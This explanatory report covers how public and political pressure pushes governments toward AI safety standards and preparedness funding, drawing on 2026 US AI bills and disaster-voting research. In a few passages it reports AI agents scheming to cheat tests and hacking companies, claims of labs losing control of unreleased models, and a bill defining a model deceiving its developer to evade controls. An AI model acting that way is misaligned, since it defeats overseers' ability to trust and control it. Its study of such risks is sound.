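# How public and political pressure leads governments to set AI safety standards and fund preparedness

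## What governments are asked to do, and the steps from demand to enforced rule

Citizens, campaign groups and elected representatives try to make governments act against disasters that have not happened yet. Much of that effort now concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them) and biotechnology, where the fear is that someone builds a dangerous pathogen or lets one escape. The politics of the two are alike. A small number of companies and laboratories make the decisions, a failure could hurt millions of people who had no say in those decisions, and nobody can point to victims because the catastrophe is still hypothetical.

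Campaigners want governments to set safety standards and fund preparedness. A safety standard is a requirement for a product, developer or laboratory, and it is binding if the law enforces it and voluntary if not. Preparedness means spending and planning before a disaster to prevent it or limit its harm. In biosecurity, this includes vaccine research, stocks of protective equipment and disease monitoring. In AI, it includes a government office with the staff and computers to test models. The two demands depend on each other, because a standard does little if no one can afford to check it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who works on AI in the House of Representatives, writes that federal oversight is only as strong as the people and tools behind it.

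### Why markets and promises may not be enough

A company that holds back a model for six months of testing loses sales and falls behind its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company who would otherwise have borne the risk. Economists call this an externality, and it leads firms to invest less in safety than the public would choose for itself.

Markets correct part of the problem, because customers leave careless firms, insurers raise premiums, and victims sue. These corrections work best on small, frequent harms, where a firm can expect to pay for the damage it does. They fail when the damage exceeds what the firm is worth. For example, a hypothetical company worth $50 billion might sell a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected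 loss is $50 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what removing the risk would be worth to everybody.

A careful developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In September 2026, five legislators behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois publicly urged AI companies to slow down, citing AI agents that had schemed to cheat tests and hacked real companies (Senator Gounardes's office, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026). Several also asked the companies for an agreement verified by third parties, which would let each company see that its rivals had slowed down too. According to Senator Wiener's office, the legislators stressed that such an agreement would not replace government action.

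Companies can make voluntary promises quickly and revise them as the technology changes. The White House Accord, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is one example. But companies can also drop such promises, outsiders struggle to check them, and they don't bind developers that never signed. Some of the pressure for law comes from inside the industry. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September 2026 urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The email is equally consistent with OpenAI welcoming a rule that binds its rivals in the AI race and with it wanting to shape a rule it sees coming.

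Few private buyers will pay for preparedness. A disease-monitoring network protects people whether or not they contribute, so each of them has a reason to let others pay. Suppliers of vaccines or masks for a future outbreak cannot count on customers until the outbreak begins, and by then it is late to start building. That leaves government as the main buyer, but government also has reasons to delay, because most other spending has current beneficiaries who complain when the money stops. These incentives are a reason to expect too little private spending, but they don't establish how much government should spend or whether a particular programme is worth its price. The odds of the worst disasters are very uncertain, and money spent preparing for a catastrophe that never comes could have gone to other needs, such as a hospital.

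### From attention to enforcement

A demand has to pass through many hands before it becomes a rule that anyone enforces. In the United States the chain runs roughly like this:

| Step | Who decides | How a campaign can stall there |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Voters, journalists, legislators | People agree but care more about something else |
| Proposal | A legislator and the staff who draft the bill | The text leaves out or weakens the demand |
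| Vote | Committee chairs and chamber leaders, then members | Leaders never schedule a vote |
| Signature | The president, or a state's governor | A veto |
| Detailed rule | The agency that the law names | The agency runs late or writes a weak rule |
| Money | Legislators who write the yearly spending laws | An office exists on paper and cannot hire |
| Enforcement | Inspectors, prosecutors, courts | Nobody checks, or the fine costs less than complying |

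Seven steps are a lot. If a campaign had a 70% chance at each one, given success at the one before, it would get through all seven about 8% of the time. At 90% a step it would still fail slightly more often than not. Real odds are not equal and they move together, since a shock that raises attention can also loosen a stuck vote, so the figures only illustrate how quickly moderate obstacles add up. (Parliamentary systems have most of the same steps, but a government there usually commands the majority it needs, and the vote and the signature seldom come apart.)

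The first step from demand to enforced rule depends on salience, or how much weight an issue carries when people vote or legislators set priorities, rather than on how many people agree. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A legislator can learn little from this, because the 91% could include almost nobody who would change their vote over the issue. The exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections is a better measure of salience. More than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centers, which many voters resent for their effect on electricity bills,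 so it doesn't show how many people had catastrophic risk in mind.

Political attention can also fade without producing a law. In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer made AI a priority and sought support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected at the time, blame what followed on his decision to do much of the work in closed meetings. Whatever the cause, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law three years later.

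Congress has had several proposals to consider. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency and independent assessment for the largest developers, on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. By then, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Leaders control the calendar, so even a widely supported bill can wait indefinitely. For this reason, after Democrats won the Senate, advocates of regulation turned to the contest for majority leader. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both contenders, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that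 the Senate was acting too slowly and that its next leader should have a plan for AI regulation from the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for enforceable guardrails, mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create, as described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The plan commits him to moving bills if he becomes leader.

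The same obstacles can stop opponents of regulation. In 2025 Republicans tried to ban state AI laws for ten years. This was an attempt at preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Trahan recounts.

A bill that passes Congress goes to the president. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and any bill faces steep odds while he holds office, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Senator Hickenlooper's office put the new Democratic caucus at up to 56 senators. With all 100 senators voting, an override takes 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join. Congress could instead attach AI provisions to one of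 the routine bills it must pass every year, which are harder for a president to veto.

A signed law often leaves the substance to rules written later. Lobbyists who lost the vote can try to influence those rules, with far fewer people watching. The FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to publish draft rules, take public comments and then issue final versions. Three sets of rules would have 180-day deadlines, according to a summary of the bill by Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026). One would set the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, its written plan for managing severe risks. Another would cover the licensing of independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would assess developers. The wording of such provisions determines who has to do what. Under the bill, for example,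 a model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts as a "critical safety incident" only if this happens outside a designed test and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The next step is funding. Congress separates authorization, a law that creates a programme or permits spending on it, from appropriation, a law that provides the money, usually for one year. A campaign can win an authorization and find the programme unfunded the following autumn, because different committees write the spending laws and they start again each year. A bill may also do little to establish the office that will carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates its new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, then assigns that person a long list of rules to write.

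Enforcement is the last step, and no federal frontier AI bill is close to it. California is further along. IAPP reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws covering audits and independent safety assessments, but on 1 December Trahan still described certifying evaluators as something the state would do soon.

### The letter of 16 September 2026

One demand from that autumn is specific enough to trace through the steps toward an enforced rule. In early September, a group of senators from both parties was negotiating a bill that seemed the best chance of passing AI safety law that year, but they disagreed over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and given the government power to block unsafe models. It would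 also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Two days after Stan's article, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders. The letter appears on the website of ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its signatories included AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports, and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for this:

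- The government, and not the companies, should set safety standards for advanced AI, and these should be mandatory and enforceable.
- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models and their development, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should be a floor. States would stay free to add stronger rules of their own.

Much of the dispute is over whether a federal rule would be a floor or a ceiling. Developers would have to meet a federal floor plus whatever California or New York added, whereas a ceiling would bar states from requiring more than federal law does. A weak federal ceiling would therefore override stronger state laws, which is the outcome the signatories feared.

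The coalition bases its case for binding rules on that summer's incidents with AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts. It argues that companies have not been open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether developers keep their own commitments. The letter names no incident and documents none of these claims, so a sceptical senator would need to find the evidence elsewhere. It also leaves open what the standards should require, which agency should write them, and how that agency should be funded. That is normal for a coalition letter, since 20 organisations can agree on a principle more easily than on a threshold. But even if the Senate granted every request, it would still have to work out the detailed rule, the funding and the enforcement.

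Two months later, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed similar ideas in an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes federal safety requirements, outside checks on developers and civil penalties. They called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors cite recent incidents and experts' warnings, and the same events had prompted the letter, so the resemblance does not prove that the letter influenced them.

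### Where people disagree

The September coalition and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors support binding federal standards. Their case rests on a comparison with other industries, none of which gets to police itself, as Jacobs puts it. On this view, the public's safety should not depend on a company's promise. Jacobs's outline also includes emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. A fair worry is that officials may not know what a good standard looks like in a field that changes every month, and that a bad one could write poor practice into law.

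Others want a single, light set of national rules. In January 2026, a group of organisations asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws for a limited time while it worked out a lasting national framework (R Street, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Their best argument is that national rules would be more predictable, because a developer offering the same model in every state must otherwise track each state's rules or build to the strictest. In March, Independent Women and other groups (2026) praised Trump's national legislative framework as a way to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The weakness of a temporary suspension is that state laws would have no replacement if Congress then failed to agree on a framework.

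A milder option is to require disclosure and leave safety decisions to developers. The California, New York and Illinois laws rely largely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), although Illinois also requires annual independent audits. Four senators from both parties have argued that disclosure lets outside evaluators assess a model's risks and helps governments and customers make better decisions, according to Senator Katie Britt's office. Britt, one of the four, has also sponsored bills to protect teenagers online, so she does not oppose stronger rules in general. Disclosure is attractive because officials don't have to decide in advance what is safe, but somebody must be able to act on the information disclosed.

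These positions shift. In a July 2026 release from Congressman Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors presented it as a targeted bill that would set uniform rules instead of a fifty-state patchwork and spare smaller companies by covering only those with large AI research budgets. By December, Trahan was rewriting it so that the government could order specific fixes or pause a model, and was calling the earlier safety and transparency requirements "table stakes".

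Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, Newsweek reports. The strongest reason for a pause is that each legislative step takes months, and rules may be useless if they arrive after AI systems start improving themselves faster than people can follow. Senator Hickenlooper's office raised the possibility of banning only that kind of self-improvement. A pause in one country does not hold back developers elsewhere, which is usually the first objection critics raise.

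The most prominent opponent of new mandatory rules is Trump. According to an adversary, his administration argues that even basic transparency requirements would surrender the American lead to China. Trahan considers this debunked, because California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026 and many of the world's top AI companies are still there. That is some evidence against the claim that any rule drives developers away, but weak evidence about stronger rules, since the California law is less than a year old and mostly requires disclosure. Investors seem to expect a cost, since technology shares fell sharply two days after the November elections, partly on fears that the new Congress would slow AI development, though AsiaOne also mentions doubts about whether the industry's huge spending will pay off. Trump did ask Congress for a national law in the framework he sent in March,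 but he objects to one that compels developers.

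## Whether voters reward politicians for preventing disasters

Presidents, governors and legislators control most of the steps between a demand and an enforced rule, and they need votes to stay in office. Preparedness looks like a bad way to win those votes. Taxpayers pay for it this year, but the benefit is a later flood or epidemic that does less harm than it would have done, possibly under a successor from the other party. Relief is more visible because it comes after everyone has seen the damage, and the people who get a cheque know they got one. If voters reward only relief, an official who wants another term has a reason to neglect preparedness even while believing in it.

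Political scientists have tested whether voters reward prevention mainly by studying floods, storms and wildfires, which happen often enough to provide data. Nobody can run the same test on an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, so the evidence applies to those only by analogy.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

The best-known test is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, by Healy and Malhotra (2009). They matched federal spending with election results in about 3,100 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up three years of spending on relief, such as payments for lost crops, and three years of spending on preparedness, such as flood control works and contingency plans. They checked whether the president's party gained votes where spending had gone up.

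Comparing a coastal county in Florida with a dry one in Nevada would show little, since the two differ in so many other ways. Healy and Malhotra therefore gave every county its own baseline (a county fixed effect), which removes anything about the county that stays the same over the period. They also gave every election its own baseline (a year fixed effect), which removes national conditions such as a recession. In simplified form, they estimated:

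vote share of the president's party = county baseline + year baseline + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × the party's previous vote share

The model uses the logarithm of one plus spending in dollars per person, so b and c measure roughly how a percentage increase in spending changes the vote.

The estimate of b was 0.454. If relief had no effect, an estimate that far from zero would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. The estimate of c was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Governors also got no significant credit for the federal money.

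Federal spending also favored disaster relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness. Counties got about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the previous election. Preparedness spending did not depend on past votes in this way.

Healy and Malhotra estimated what this costs the public by calculating how much damage preparedness spending prevents. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1%, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million in damage. That is $7.37 per dollar spent within one four-year cycle. Projects such as levees keep preventing damage in later cycles, and including those cycles raises the estimate to about $15 per dollar. This assumes that the money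 could have earned 4% a year elsewhere and that the projects lose 6% of their value each year.

These figures are imprecise. Given the standard error on the 0.105, the one-cycle figure has a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over projects that the government chose to build, presumably the more urgent ones, so the next project would probably save less. But it counts only property and crops, so any lives saved are an additional benefit. Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15, and Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* cites $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce.

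Healy and Malhotra found no detectable effect of preparedness spending on votes, but they did not show that it wins fewer votes per dollar than relief spending. Preparedness budgets were so small that a 1% increase cost about $8 million over a four-year term, against $122 million for relief. Their best estimate is that preparedness spending wins no votes. At the top of the 95% range for that estimate, however, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a dollar of preparedness would win at least as many votes as a dollar of relief, and perhaps twice as many.

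A later study of French mayors found a similar pattern. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) examined mayors who ran again between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster significantly lowered a mayor's chances of re-election. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for having them.

### Why preparedness might earn nothing

Healy and Malhotra considered five explanations, and their data could test some of them better than others.

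The best-supported explanation for why voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness is that they reward private benefits and ignore public ones. Much relief is money paid to a particular farmer or household, while preparedness is mostly levees and training that protect everyone nearby. Healy and Malhotra found that relief payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. They could not properly test whether voters also reward preparedness spending on individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

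Voters may also fail to reward prevention because they seldom hear about it. Reporters cover rescues but rarely drainage projects. If this were the only reason, very large projects might earn some votes, since people are more likely to notice them, but Healy and Malhotra found no size above which voters responded. They did not measure news coverage, so this explanation is still largely open.

Voters may also give credit too late, after the official who funded the work has left office. But projects that began and ended within one presidential term, about 45% of preparedness spending, earned no detectable votes either. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because in one version of the estimate the 95% confidence interval includes an effect more than half as large as that of relief spending.

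Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which fits badly with the idea that voters remember only the last few months. When Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, they mean that voters reward nothing until a disaster has happened.

The remaining possible explanation is that voters cannot see the damage that preparedness prevents. A resident can see water in the street but not how much deeper it would have been without the new channel. Healy and Malhotra did not test this directly. Their closest check found that voters in counties with more preparedness in the previous cycle did not treat the president's party better when damage came.

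All five explanations make voters look somewhat careless, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters produce the same outcome. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, explains that the model assumes voters know less than politicians about whether a prevention project is needed, and that corrupt politicians can profit from the spending whether or not the project is needed.

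Suppose, in a simplified version of Gailmard and Patty's model with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 incumbents are corrupt and always push for a big flood project. The 80 honest ones do so only when the risk justifies it, say 30% of the time, so 20 corrupt incumbents and 24 honest ones push for the project. A voter who sees a big project and can't judge the need should put the chance of corruption at 20 in 44, or 45%. A random challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so the voter does better to vote the spender out. Honest incumbents can foresee this, so they leave useful projects unbuilt. In the full model, voters end up certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

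If voters doubt the particular project and politician, a campaign advertising the benefits of preparedness in general would not help much, but an independent body vouching that the project is needed might.

### What voters say when asked

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from election results. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked people directly and got very different results. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, when Covid-19 had faded from the news. Both samples came from an online panel, with quotas and weights to make them resemble the country. They call preparedness "prevention" and use the term for both natural and public health disasters.

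When asked which the government should prioritise, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Support for prevention was also slightly higher when respondents rated each kind of spending separately, after a warning that more spending might mean higher taxes. Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government wanted prevention first.

People often hold weak opinions on matters they have never considered, so Gilens and colleagues tested whether support for prevention would weaken when people read opposing arguments. They showed everyone nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sides. The corresponding figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Before mentioning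 prevention, they also asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention, compared with 33% for relief.

In the most relevant test, each respondent rated four versions of an imaginary governor seeking re-election. The governor had increased spending on prevention, on relief, on both or on neither, and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for any increase. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. The pattern held when Gilens and colleagues used only the first version each person rated, so it doesn't come merely from people comparing the four.

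They then looked at real votes and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt solely with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of the eleven, or 82%, compared with 75% of all such proposals over a similar period. One more defeat would have put the approval rate for disaster preparation slightly below that average. Legislatures also choose when to hold these votes, sometimes just after a disaster. Still, the approved measures were not trivial, and in one of them Texans agreed to spend $800 million on flood mitigation.

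Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, had earlier asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent put 48% into preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, while Gilens and colleagues read it as mass support. The latter reading is more convincing because, by Bechtel and Mannino's own count, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received only about 3% of the combined spending.

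Other results from Bechtel and Mannino are less encouraging for campaigners. When they described a dam that would cost $2 million and save about $20 million in flood damage, more than 30% of respondents opposed it or were indifferent. Living through a disaster had no consistent effect on people's views, whether Bechtel and Mannino used respondents' own accounts or records of local damage. Information had a real effect, but a small one relative to the savings it described. People who read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion moved about $5 million more of their $100 million into preparedness.

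### What legislators believe about voters

If the public supports preparedness, officials may not know it. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was about equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both the public and legislators were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. According to a 2035 Initiative brief that draws on this survey, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

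Legislators may underestimate how many people support preparedness, which a good poll could correct, or they may know about the support and discount it, which isn't obviously a mistake. If Healy and Malhotra are right, a legislator who ignores voters' views on preparedness loses nothing at the next election. In the survey, as Gilens and colleagues describe it, respondents who had seen their state's spending and past losses wanted about six times the current budget for both preparedness and relief, so they probably weren't thinking hard about the cost.

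Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, tells officials that they are wrong to expect voters to punish them for spending on prevention. In Georgia Tech's summary of the research, he attaches three conditions: the spending is not wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain why it is needed. The first two would also address the voter's suspicion in Gailmard and Patty's model.

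### Whether both findings can be true

Voters could favour prevention and still not reward it if they never learn who provided it. Suppose an official has $10 million to spend on a flood-prone area. By Healy and Malhotra's figures, spending it on relief would earn about 370 votes, or one per $27,000. Spending it on prevention would earn no votes but would avoid about $70 million of damage in the next term, or about $7 for each dollar spent.

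| Relief | Prevention | Votes gained | Later damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 370 | $0 |
| $9 million | $1 million | 333 | $7 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | 185 | $35 million |
| $0 | $10 million | 0 | $70 million |

Moving the first million to prevention costs the official 37 votes and saves the area $7 million. An official who cares only about re-election never makes the move. (In reality each extra dollar of relief would buy fewer votes than the last, and victims need some relief whatever the official does, so the best split for the area isn't the bottom row.)

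If everybody hears about relief, and the voters who hear about prevention reward it 3.3 times as strongly, as in the experiment with the imaginary governor, then prevention wins more votes per dollar than relief only when more than about 30% of voters know about it. None of these studies measured that share, but 30% seems optimistic for a typical drainage project.

Several pieces of evidence fit this account. A ballot measure informs the voter of the prevention project by its nature, and voters usually approve. When the US disaster agency FEMA gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each in the late 1990s and brought local businesses and leaders into the work, the programme, called Project Impact, was hard for residents to miss. The Democrats, who held the White House, gained 1.9 points more in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, according to Healy and Malhotra, who warn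 that other differences between the counties could explain it. (The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it was later credited with limiting.)

Hartmann's experiment in Malawi suggests that voters also need to know whether the prevention worked. He surveyed 810 people in 36 southern villages, in a region that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament, who differed at random on seven points. Some points described effort, such as working hard on a preparedness plan or attending meetings to coordinate relief. Others described results, such as a plan that had limited the flood damage, or a donation to the village. Relief effort won more support than preparedness effort, but a plan that had limited the damage won about as much as a donation. A visit to the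 disaster site won the most support of all. Hartmann concludes that voters value prevention that works and doubt that effort alone will deliver it. His comparison of effort with results is imperfect, because a donation isn't really the result of a coordination meeting.

In the American survey, Gilens and colleagues told respondents that prevention is "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which suggests that the spending works. Respondents may have been endorsing successful prevention, which nearly everyone would want, while real voters see a tax and a promise that it will prevent a disaster.

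Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that voters merely lack information. Debris removal is highly visible, yet it brought the president's party no electoral gain. California gave homeowners in wildfire-prone areas a direct private benefit by barring insurers from dropping them. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports no overall gain for incumbents from this policy, and only a modest one where residents had previously experienced little insurance disruption. Voters seem to have judged the policy against the disruption they had already experienced.

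The most likely interpretation is that most voters favour prevention, but few know who paid for it or whether it worked, and even those who know give it little weight. A survey about an imaginary governor cannot measure that weight, because respondents learn only one fact about the governor's record and that fact decides their answer. In a real election, voters also consider prices, party loyalty and everything else.

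### What polls on AI rules measure

Polling on AI shows the same gap between agreement and salience. Quinnipiac found 91% support for safety guardrails, which is about as lopsided as American opinion gets. A legislator who supports guardrails could still lose votes overall, because a small group that cares a lot can outweigh a much larger one that cares only a little. Suppose 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue. Suppose also that the other 9% of respondents all oppose guardrails, and that 20% of them would change their vote. Supporting guardrails would then gain the legislator 0.9 percentage points and lose 1.8. Real opponents are probably fewer and less determined than this example assumes.

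Voters in the November 2026 exit poll said how much AI and data centers had mattered, which comes closer to measuring salience. But voters don't always explain their own choices well, and their answers don't show which way the issue influenced their votes.

Voters' concern about a disaster can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were not identical, which explains some of the drop, but concern fairly clearly fell. A poll taken soon after a summer of incidents with AI agents may likewise overstate how much the issue will matter to voters at the next election.

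Pollsters could improve their surveys by drawing on the disaster research. They could ask what worries people before mentioning AI, describe the drawbacks of the rules, such as slower products or a narrower lead over China, and have respondents choose between candidates who also differ on several other issues. If support for AI rules still affected votes under those conditions, legislators would have good reason to take it seriously.

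The disaster studies also suggest that campaigners will find it easier to win safety standards than the money to enforce them. A legislator who passes an AI law can claim credit the same day, and most of the immediate cost falls on the companies it binds. Funding the inspectors and testing laboratories behind the law each year is much more like funding a levee, because taxpayers bear the cost and few people notice the work even when it succeeds.

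## What messages from constituents and briefings from lobbyists achieve

Legislators can underestimate how many voters want preparedness, and they seldom have polls of their own districts to check against. They rely partly on calls, emails, letters and visits from constituents. Campaign groups try to increase this contact and also send lobbyists to brief legislators in person. Researchers have tested both methods in field experiments, choosing at random which legislators get the message or the briefing, so any later difference in how legislators act is probably due to either the method or chance.

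### How an office handles a message

In a congressional office, junior staff usually read the mail first. They check that the sender lives in the district or state, then log the subject and the sender's position. The legislator rarely sees an individual email. The aide who advises on the subject may see a tally and perhaps one letter with a memorable story.

Messages and briefings can affect a legislator's position. Forty calls about a bill nobody had mentioned before are a sign that some voters will notice the vote. A group that can get hundreds of people to call on the same afternoon can probably also get them to vote. A briefing on how the bill would work may help a legislator who has had no time to study it.

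Staff pay attention to effort, since a letter that took half an hour to write is better evidence of concern than a form letter that took two minutes. In a 2011 Congressional Management Foundation survey, summarised in Michael Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives*, senior congressional staff ranked visits, individual messages, lobbyists and form messages in descending order of influence, although most said form messages had some influence. Dickens doubts that staff would admit to ignoring constituents, which is a good reason to prefer evidence from experiments.

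The tally can also mislead because Americans prefer to contact politicians of their own party, as Broockman and Ryan (2016) found in *Preaching to the Choir*. In the 17 states that then had one senator from each party, people said they were more likely to write to their own party's senator, even about a missing benefit payment. When an interest group asked people in such states to petition or call a senator, they responded more often if the senator was from their own party. Senators may therefore hear little from people in the other party who want AI rules.

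### Experiments with constituents' messages

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first of two experiments on constituents' messages in New Hampshire, with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. He took 120 of the state's 424 legislators, directed the coalition's email campaign at a random selection of them, and compared them with the rest of the 120 in two pivotal votes (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). The emails raised support by about 20 percentage points. Legislators in the email group received an average of only three each, according to Dickens, who found this hard to believe until he worked out that a New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people.

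The estimate is very imprecise. If there were 60 legislators in each group and about half supported the policy, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The true effect could be anywhere from a couple of points to nearly 40.

Bergan and Richard Cole then tested whether phone calls influence legislators in Michigan, where a coalition wanted a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. They balanced the state's 148 legislators on party, committee membership and past votes, and randomly assigned them to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm called voters in the chosen districts, briefly described the bill and offered to connect supporters to their legislator. Bergan reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

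More calls brought no clear gain. The effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group than in the others, but that difference could be due to chance. With so few legislators in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. But Bergan's explanation is plausible: outside a few prominent issues, state legislators hear from so few constituents that a handful of calls may be enough to show that somebody cares, and further calls add little.

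Bergan had expected phone calls to work better than emails, as he wrote in the conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). The estimated effect was larger for emails, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two methods. Both estimates may also be too high, because small experiments that happen to find large effects are more likely to be published.

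A poll gives legislators information about voters without the pressure of a campaign. In 2008, before New Mexico's legislature met in a special session, Butler and Nickerson asked 10,690 residents what they thought of the governor's spending plans. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. A later reanalysis nearly doubled the estimated effect by accounting for legislators who shared the results with colleagues, but *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) reported a coding error in that reanalysis, so the larger estimate is unreliable.

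Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, by contrast, concluded from another field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. Both results could be right if legislators use a poll they are handed just before a vote but don't go looking for one. A district poll is also riskier for a campaign than a wave of calls, because it loses votes wherever the public disagrees with the campaign. This risk is smaller for supporters of AI guardrails than for most campaigns, since the public overwhelmingly agrees with them.

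### Experiments with lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists who gave policy information to randomly chosen state legislators, and then counted how many legislators publicly backed the lobbyist's position.

| Legislators in the experiment | Lobbyist and method | Measure of support | Effect in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
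| 81 in a Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, face-to-face briefings on veterans' bills | Cosponsoring the bill | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 210 in a Northern state, 2016 | A college's own lobbyist, emails on education funding | Tweeting support | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 206 in the same state, 2017 | The same lobbyist, emails and post | Tweeting support | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 196 in the same state, 2018 | President of a colleges' association, email on student aid | Tweeting support | 0.0 (0.0) |

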